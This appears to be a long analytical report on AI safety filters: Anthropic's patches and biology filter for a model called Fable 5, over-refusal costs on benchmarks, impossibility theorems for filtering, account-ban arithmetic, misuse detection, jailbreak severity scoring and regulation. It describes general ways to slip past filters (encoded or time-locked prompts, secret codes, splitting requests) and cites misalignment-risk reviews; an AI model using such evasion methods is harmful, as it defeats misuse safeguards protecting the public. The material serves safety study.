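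The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic published no rate for variants of it. When the new filter flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. For this task, the patch may therefore do little more than change which model answers. This fits Anthropic's aim of blocking the abilities that only Fable 5 has. But it also means that, by the company's own account, the patch added little safety, while programmers got more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

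FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return. It found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, and the filters blocked every plain request in that area. This is independent evidence that the safeguards were strong against common attacks. But a narrow bypass like Amazon's would not have counted as universal, so the test can't show whether similar ones remained.

### Narrowing the biology filter

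Anthropic knew at launch that the biology filter was too broad. The filter blocked almost everything on the subject because making a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Safe and dangerous biology requests are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

The 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helping patients, students and clinicians. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

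The announcement gives no miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that the filter lets through. Anthropic wrote only that it had checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without a miss rate, readers can't tell whether the 85% reduction came partly from letting more dangerous requests through. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests or only five.

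A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold at which the filter acts, but this also lets more dangerous requests through. Training the filter to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately can reduce false positives without that effect. Anthropic says it did some of both, retraining its filter to recognise finer differences and moving the boundary so that more requests pass.

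Narrowing the filter weakens its protection against jailbreaks, which a simple test may not show. Anthropic had earlier explained that with a safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material blocked as a precaution. With a smaller margin, the same bypass could reach something dangerous. The update was still reasonable, because the old filter was blocking questions about lab results. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, while the broad filter was still in place, so the model's perfect result in biology doesn't apply to the narrower filter.

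### What the filters cost in test scores

Outside evaluators measured what users lost. Most of them used Anthropic's programming interface, where a flagged request got no answer unless the customer had switched on the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from the launch version of Fable 5. The evaluator Vals AI ran its tests with the fallback on, then calculated a second score that counted every fallback as a failure.

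| Test | Score with fallback to Opus 4.8 | Score if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely changed, but on the science questions Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The difference of 37.6 percentage points between the two scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Someone using Claude's own apps would usually have received a good answer from the older model, but a company that had built its product on the interface without the fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of these questions.

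The launch average of under 5% of sessions therefore obscured how heavily a minority of users were affected. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Its notes, *Claude Fable 5*, list two general tests, MMLU Pro and MMMU, among those most affected by the fallback, so the effect wasn't confined to specialist exams. The evaluator Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions.

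The fallback also lowered the quality of work on some long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work with software tools, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those it handed over. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. The answers didn't show which model had done the work, so the evaluators had to search separate logs to find out.

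Fable 5 also had a drawback unrelated to refusals, which was that Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could investigate new jailbreaks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions. Businesses with confidential data also had to choose between sharing it with Anthropic and not using the model.

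The refusals were also uneven before Fable 5. *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models identical biology research prompts in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as elsewhere, though the uncertainty is wide (roughly 6 to 78 times after allowing for differences between models). Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same policy code, so the study attributes them to the route by which users reach the model, not to the weights.

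A low refusal rate isn't a good sign by itself. Three of the 19 models failed to refuse even a set of 15 prompts that every model should refuse. An evaluation needs to penalize both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does. Its index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The refusals get more weight, but a model that refused everything would still score badly. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves more ambiguous ones for later, so it may not capture much of what professional biologists lost.

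The same safeguards can let harmful requests through while blocking legitimate ones. Constantin reports that while Cisco's researchers were getting biological weapons information out of chatbots, the safeguards were blocking the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, among others.

### Later versions

Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026, and its filters still interrupted a lot of legitimate work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes refusals as frequent on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, 23 of 267 tasks needed a fallback to an older Claude model. The score was 85.02% with the fallbacks and 79.03% without them, so the older models completed 16 of those 23 tasks.

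LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, found that the refusal rate also depended on the program used to run the model. On one test of biological data analysis, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3% of the time in another program, Pi. This is probably because each program adds its own text to the user's request, and the filters check that text too. Claude Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most tests. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a published refusal rate unless it uses the same software.

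The share of harmless prompts that a model answers can also change over time. SecureBio now repeats a test of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers the month to 5 November. Most models' results hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. SecureBio doesn't explain the increase. A change to the filters is a plausible cause, because a developer can change them without releasing a new model.

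Anthropic has begun to replace the general filter with checks on who the user is for some professionals. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved specialists access to several Claude models with safeguards more permissive for biology. This should reduce false positives for people who can prove what they do. Students, independent researchers and others without an institutional affiliation will find it harder to qualify, so the remaining false positives may mostly affect them.

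## Can any filter be complete in principle?

Developers can reduce a filter's mistakes with better training data, but every filter tested so far has either missed some attacks or blocked some harmless requests. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can avoid both kinds of mistake. Some of their proofs also apply to retrained models. How much these results matter in practice depends on their assumptions, several of which don't hold for deployed systems.

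### Predicting what a program will do

Language models write programs, and a filter may have to decide whether a program is malware before anyone runs it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can do this correctly for every program. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about questions that concern what a program does, not how its text looks. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, the question is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

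Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) illustrates its proof with a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, states that no such number exists. A filter that certified the program as safe would therefore have settled the conjecture. A programmer can replace this search with any other computation, so a filter that classified all such programs correctly could be used to determine whether any given computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every computation.

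*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether an output breaks it. A filter can therefore perfectly enforce a ban on listed phrases, but not a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, because no procedure can determine this for every program.

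For an undecidable rule, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If the mistakes were finite, a list of corrections would make the filter perfect, which undecidability rules out. A filter can catch every forbidden output by blocking too much, but then it also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. A blacklist of known programs does even worse. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a proof that no finite blacklist blocks every dangerous program.

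Retraining has the same limit. Another theorem by Amer and colleagues implies that if a model never writes a harmful program, there are also infinitely many harmless programs it cannot write.

Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A perfect filter is therefore possible in principle, as a table with a verdict for every output. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers, so nobody could write the table. A perfect filter is also possible in principle if the rule covers only a program's first million steps, because the filter can run the program that far and check whether it breaks the rule. But Pérez-Acle proves that any filter that is always right must take nearly a million steps on some programs.

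The hard cases seem to be rare unless someone creates them on purpose. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with some built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are not much like the ones a coding assistant writes.

The undecidability argument is also weaker for advice than for code. Amer and colleagues extend their proof to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but they assume a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human does this, so the proof doesn't rule out a perfect filter for bomb-making instructions.

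Their results also explain why permission limits can be exact, since code that stops an action just before it happens doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. This works if the developer has listed the harmful actions and the code checks every action and can stop it.

### Disguised answers and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument holds even when outputs have a maximum length. A user might ask a model to write its answer in a secret code. If the user can decode the answer, it is as harmful as the plain version. But any innocent text stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that has to account for every code the user might know must therefore block everything or nothing.

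This standard is so extreme that even a weather report is suspect, because two people could have agreed on a secret meaning for it. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues also covers only filters that check outputs. In practice, a user who wants the model to answer in a secret code usually has to explain the code to it, and an input filter can detect that explanation, as Anthropic's does.

Harmless answers can also be combined into something harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses. A user could request them in separate conversations and put them together. Checking each answer separately can't prevent this, because each one is harmless. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help either, because the model never receives one. In theory, each answer could contribute as little as one bit of information,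 through the choice between two permitted answers, and a long enough series could convey any text.

A user who splits up a request has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, so the method is more useful to an expert than to a novice. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model can safely give out the letters of the alphabet, since anyone who could arrange them into a dangerous text would already know the text. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, as OpenAI does, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or companies. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and manage the risk with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

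### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies want a filter to use much less computation than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can let harmful requests past the filter. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for sealing messages. Sealing a message is quick, but opening it takes a fixed number of steps that extra processors can't speed up. An attacker can therefore seal a harmful request so that the model has time to open it but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues also show that the sealed request can look just like an ordinary prompt, so the filter can't block these attacks by rejecting everything it can't open.

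Informally, the theorem is that for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to write harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved.

Gluch gave a lecture on the result at MIT in April 2026. Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes, *Lecture 18* (2026), explain why the theorem assumes the filter is weaker than the model. A company with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in place of the model. If the filter weren't trustworthy, the company would have to solve the same safety problem for the filter. The theorem doesn't rule out that a filter as powerful as the model could succeed.

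The notes also state how large the gap has to be. If the model can take t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the model can take a million steps, the theorem covers filters limited to well under a thousand. A filter with 1% of the model's steps would have 10,000, so a filter can use much less computation than the model and still be too powerful for the theorem to cover.

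The theorem also establishes only that "there is a model" open to this attack, and the model in the proof is one that specifically looks for sealed requests and obeys them. As Marinov and Fitzgerald note, the theorem doesn't show that a given deployed model is vulnerable. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result. In the final version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model. That is a good answer for a regulator, but a company filtering its own model only needs a filter that works for that model.

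Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. The filter Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written, and between 66% and 88% when the researchers encoded them in various ways. ShieldGemma, a smaller filter, let through 79% as written and between 78% and 92% encoded. These results support the idea that weak filters miss prompts they would have to decode, although a prompt that gets past a filter doesn't always produce a harmful answer. A lack of computing power can't explain all the failures, because Llama Guard 2 missed a third of the unencoded prompts even though it has 8 billion weights and one of the models it guarded has only 3 billion.

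The theorem inspired a practical attack by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues that worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine attributes its success to filters that were too weak to decode the requests. Ball and colleagues say the same attack got past the safety mechanisms inside the models. If they are right, the attack is as much a problem for retraining as for filters.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, including some with more computing power than the model. The proof applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They concede that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

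### Behaviours that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a corresponding limit for training. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability that the model assigns to each text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under its bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α smaller. β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. It is a lower bound on how strongly, on average, each new sentence from the bad part indicates that the text came from that part rather than the good one. γ describes how bad the behaviour is. Behaviour is scored from −1 to +1, and the bad part's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.

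The theorem states that if α is above zero, some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small margin ε. The prompt needs about

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The proof rests on the way a model uses the text so far to work out what kind of text it is continuing. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in that part's favour by roughly e^β or more. Repeated multiplication soon makes up for a very small α.

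For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, a bad part with a weight of 1 in 66 million (log 1/α = 18) takes five sentences to bring out. One that is 160,000 times rarer (log 1/α = 30) takes only seven. A limit on prompt length would therefore have to be very strict to help.

The theorem guarantees that some prompt will produce the bad behaviour, and some common safeguards only make that prompt longer. A system prompt adds length roughly in proportion to its own. In a test on Llama 2 13B, the default system prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. If a developer generates several answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the added length is the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by β. For 100 answers and a β of 5, that is less than one sentence.

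Training may even make a rare behaviour easier to bring out. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as high in the safety-trained Llama model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training might reduce α and raise β at the same time.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to check. It requires the bad part of a model to stay bad after every possible prompt, but nobody can separate that part from the rest of a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. They tested personality and opinions, such as agreeableness and views on immigration, but not dangerous knowledge.

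The theorem applies to behaviour that a model has learned and training has suppressed, which is how most refusal training works, as long as the other assumptions hold. A tiny probability of producing a harmful text isn't enough, because language models normally give every text some probability, including a correct recipe for a nerve agent. If a model never learned the recipe, no part of it reliably produces the recipe, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a prompt can bring it out.

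### From existence to cost

A proof that a bypass exists doesn't establish how much effort an attacker needs to find it. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,200, and these theorems hold at either price. The theorems also don't set a minimum error rate for ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, although no general method can build such filters for an undecidable rule. However, an attacker can look for outputs outside the usual pattern.

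Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing a weakness because it looks contrived. Experts had seen a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity before an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to keep looking for practical versions of these attacks, but it isn't evidence that every theoretical weakness can be exploited in practice. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that more filtering reduced harmful answers but didn't eliminate them on any model. This is weak evidence because the study identified harm by keywords.

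The proofs by Ball and colleagues cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to a probe that reads the model's activations. The researchers conclude that safety requires access to the internals. If the model has already decoded a hidden request, a probe doesn't need the computing power to decode it again. It still has to recognise the request from the activations, and only attacks on real systems can show how reliably it does so.

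But undecidability applies to probes too. A fixed model's activations can be computed from the prompt and the answer, so a probe is another procedure for judging text, and the theorem by Amer and colleagues covers all such procedures.

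## When is it acceptable to rely on patches alone?

Every filter misses something, so a developer who relies on filters has to decide how much failure to accept. A developer who relies only on patches responds to failures by changing the filters or system prompt, and leaves the model's own behaviour and knowledge as they are. The leading developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they handle some individual failures with patches alone, as OpenAI did with the goblins in Codex. A business that rents a closed model may have no other option, because it usually can't retrain the weights.

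### Six conditions

Whether outside patches are enough depends on:

- how bad the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it;
- whether the weights stay private;
- whether the developer can specify the forbidden output exactly;
- how quickly the developer notices and repairs a bypass;
- whether weaker public models give the same help;
- whether the failure needs an attacker.

A quick repair helps most when the harm builds up slowly or can be undone. If a chatbot starts giving 1,000 rude answers a day and its developer takes three days to notice and correct this, the harm is limited to 3,000 rude answers. If the chatbot instead gives one person complete instructions for making a pathogen, even a same-day repair comes too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately when considering what a misaligned model could do inside the company.

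Keeping a model's weights private matters when the weights themselves contain something dangerous, such as knowledge about pathogens. It matters much less for protecting a login token in the system prompt, because publishing the weights wouldn't reveal the token.

A low measured failure rate is much better evidence about accidents than about misuse. A model that insults one ordinary user in 10,000 will probably insult about the same proportion next month. But if one attack in 10,000 gets past a filter, the person who finds it can use it again and share it.

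### What a ban is worth

A developer can tolerate an imperfect filter more easily if attackers lose their accounts before they get past it. In this invented example, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability d. An attacker who fails without being banned is back where they started. The chance P of ever succeeding with one account is therefore

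P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × P,

which gives

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p at 1% and d at 10%, P is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. The account lasts about nine attempts on average. Without bans, d is 0 and P is 1, so an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually.

New accounts weaken this protection. With k accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. The table keeps p at 1%.

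| Chance of a ban after each failure (invented) | One account | Five accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

In the last row an account rarely survives its first failure, yet 20 accounts still give the attacker a one-in-five chance.

The time it takes to open a new account can therefore matter more than the ban rate. At a 10% ban rate, an attacker who can always open another account needs 100 attempts on average and loses about ten accounts. The attempts take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The bans add less than an hour if a new account takes five minutes to open, but almost three weeks if identity checks stretch that to two days.

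The example assumes that p and d stay the same. Real attackers raise p by learning from their failures and lower d by learning which requests attract attention. They can also practise on another company's model. But a developer can link accounts that belong to the same person and ban them together. The attacker may also need more than one success, since a weapons project could need dozens of answers, though a technique that works once may keep working until the developer patches it.

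Automatic bans would also affect honest users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of a biologist's requests, and 10% of those flags lead to a ban. Each request then has a 0.5% chance of causing a ban, and the biologist has a 39% chance of losing the account within 100 requests.

### Putting bans into a safety argument

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such estimates to justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue.

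The developer tests bans separately from the other safeguards. Red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then estimates how many harmful requests an attacker can get answered for a given amount of effort.

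Next, the developer estimates how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed, with and without the AI model. The difference is the added risk, which has to stay below a threshold chosen in advance.

The safety case also requires a developer that relies on repairs to show that risk would stay below the threshold for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long the developer needs to notice a problem and respond. A company that can repair its filters in a day needs a smaller margin than one that takes weeks. If a single day without safeguards could cause a catastrophe, fast repairs can't satisfy this requirement.

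The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it doesn't apply to a well-funded group. It also depends on more than patches, because the hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse and updates both the model and its filters every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. No company in the cases above retrained its main model that quickly.

### Noticing misuse

The ban rate d depends on how well a company can detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

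On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so the share of real misuse that self-assessment catches could be lower. An attack that persuades Claude that a request is harmless might also distort its assessment.

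The false-positive rate was 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That is acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely but far too high for automatic bans. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it can interrupt an attacker's long project but can't take back answers already given.

Companies also rely on outsiders to report bypasses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic now accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 from anyone. It doesn't pay for them, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. The article praises the programme's openness and calls for it to cover biological and other weapons too.

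### How severe is a bypass?

Anthropic holds that perfect robustness is probably impossible, so it wants developers to match their response to the severity of each jailbreak. It proposed four criteria when it redeployed Fable 5, and later Anthropic published an early draft of a scoring system for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The criteria are:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
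- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The combined scores give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example when the developer has no repair available in the near term, but they cannot lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

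If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but today it would get level 0 because every security scanner can already find the flaw.

By Anthropic's own tests, the bypass that Amazon found in Fable 5 would probably score zero too, since weaker models could do the same work. The US government evidently judged it more serious. A shared scale could help settle such disagreements, but outsiders should check the scoring because developers have an interest in low scores.

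Measuring harm against what other models offer could also let each company use the others' failures to excuse its own. Suppose three companies guard the same dangerous ability, and one company's filters fail. Attackers can now get the ability from that company, so jailbreaks of the other two models appear to add no further harm, even though attackers would have had no help if all three companies had kept their filters working. The condition about weaker models is therefore most convincing when the help is openly available and no company could withdraw it, as with published weights or ordinary security tools.

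The draft covers only cybersecurity. It leaves out failures without an attacker, and reversibility is not one of its four criteria.

### The case for several safeguards

FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard that every leading model should meet. As Timm and colleagues define it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers should make sure that common jailbreaks can't reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already use, but even a model that passes may be insecure. The report suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

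The standard concerns results, so in principle a developer could meet it with a wrapper alone. Timm and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning and activations, filter inputs and outputs independently, train the model to rank instructions correctly, and test jailbreaks in combination.

Of these measures, only the training changes the model's weights. The main objection is to relying on a single filter rather than to relying on safeguards outside the model. Timm and colleagues compare good safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine, and say that text filters should not stand alone because attackers can disguise their requests. They attribute the strongest protection they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. A company that adds its first filter shortly before a release shouldn't expect the same results.

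Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical of layering defences. They call detectors "useful—but limited" because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attackers, but stacking more of them doesn't solve the underlying problem. The two views are compatible if the layers are different enough that they don't make the same mistakes.

Nasr and colleagues don't consider retraining a reliable alternative either. In earlier work on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed to stop new ones. Only searching for new attacks during training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. So a developer who finds patches outside the model inadequate can't assume that retraining will work.

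### When a model can't do much harm

A weak wrapper may also be acceptable if the model behind it can't do serious damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion about the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards or the alignment training.

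The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but requested only minor changes.

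This kind of safety lasts only until the models become more capable, which can happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer who tolerates weak safeguards because a model is limited therefore has to justify that choice again for every new model.

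For misuse, developers often can no longer argue that a model is too limited to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues start from a model that could meaningfully help with a dangerous task if it had no safeguards, so their safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or a minimum cost of breaking a model. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws make a company's promises public, but the company still decides how strong its safeguards should be.

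The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce serious risks. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, safeguards should be able to withstand deliberate attacks, but the code sets no numerical standard for this.

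Companies therefore set most of the specific commitments themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks, including safeguards for deployed models. Companies can also revise these policies. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

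The US government has instead intervened in individual releases. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, fix them and tell the government about malicious activity. Both companies asked for a more predictable process. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under a voluntary agreement with the White House. Until governments define how good safeguards must be, meeting the legal requirements is weak evidence that a patch is good enough.

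### Three cases

The conditions give different answers for an embarrassing tone, a secret that the developer knows, and help with a biological weapon.

| Condition | Embarrassing tone | Leak of a login token | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Minor, and the company can apologise | Possibly serious, but the company can replace the token | Possibly catastrophic and irreversible |
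| Do the weights need to stay private? | Not for safety | No, if the token is only in the prompt | Yes |
| Can the developer specify the output exactly? | No, but an instruction can describe it | Yes, for exact copies | No |
| Is a repair within a day fast enough? | Usually | Only if nobody uses the token first | Not if the attacker already has the answer |
| Do weaker public models give the same help? | Irrelevant | No | Sometimes |
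| Does it need an attacker? | Usually not | Often | Yes |

A new system prompt is usually enough to fix an embarrassing tone. The developer should check that the prompt doesn't make the answers worse, and keep measuring the tone after each new version of the model. But a prompt is enough only if the failure is as harmless as it looks. GPT-4o's flattery came with encouragement to act on impulse, which can cause harm that an apology doesn't repair. In such a case, a prompt is a reasonable emergency measure while the company rolls back or retrains the model.

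A leaked token is a good case for a patch outside the model, though keeping the token out of the prompt is better. If that isn't possible, the developer can check the output for the exact token and use one that expires quickly and gives access to very little. Retraining the model to keep secrets would be slower and less certain. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't count their disclosure as a security problem, which is a sensible policy for any company that keeps secrets out of its prompts.

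Help with a biological weapon meets almost none of the conditions for relying on patches alone. It matters little that weaker models can answer some of the questions when the newest model gives better help. Developers also cannot count on jailbreaks to lower the quality of the answers. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

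A filter is worth having here and may be the strongest single protection. But the developer also needs a model that refuses on its own, monitoring across conversations, identity checks that make bans hard to evade, and strong security for the weights. If these measures still leave too much risk, the developer can block almost all biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, or restrict the full model to vetted specialists and leave the dangerous knowledge out of the public version.
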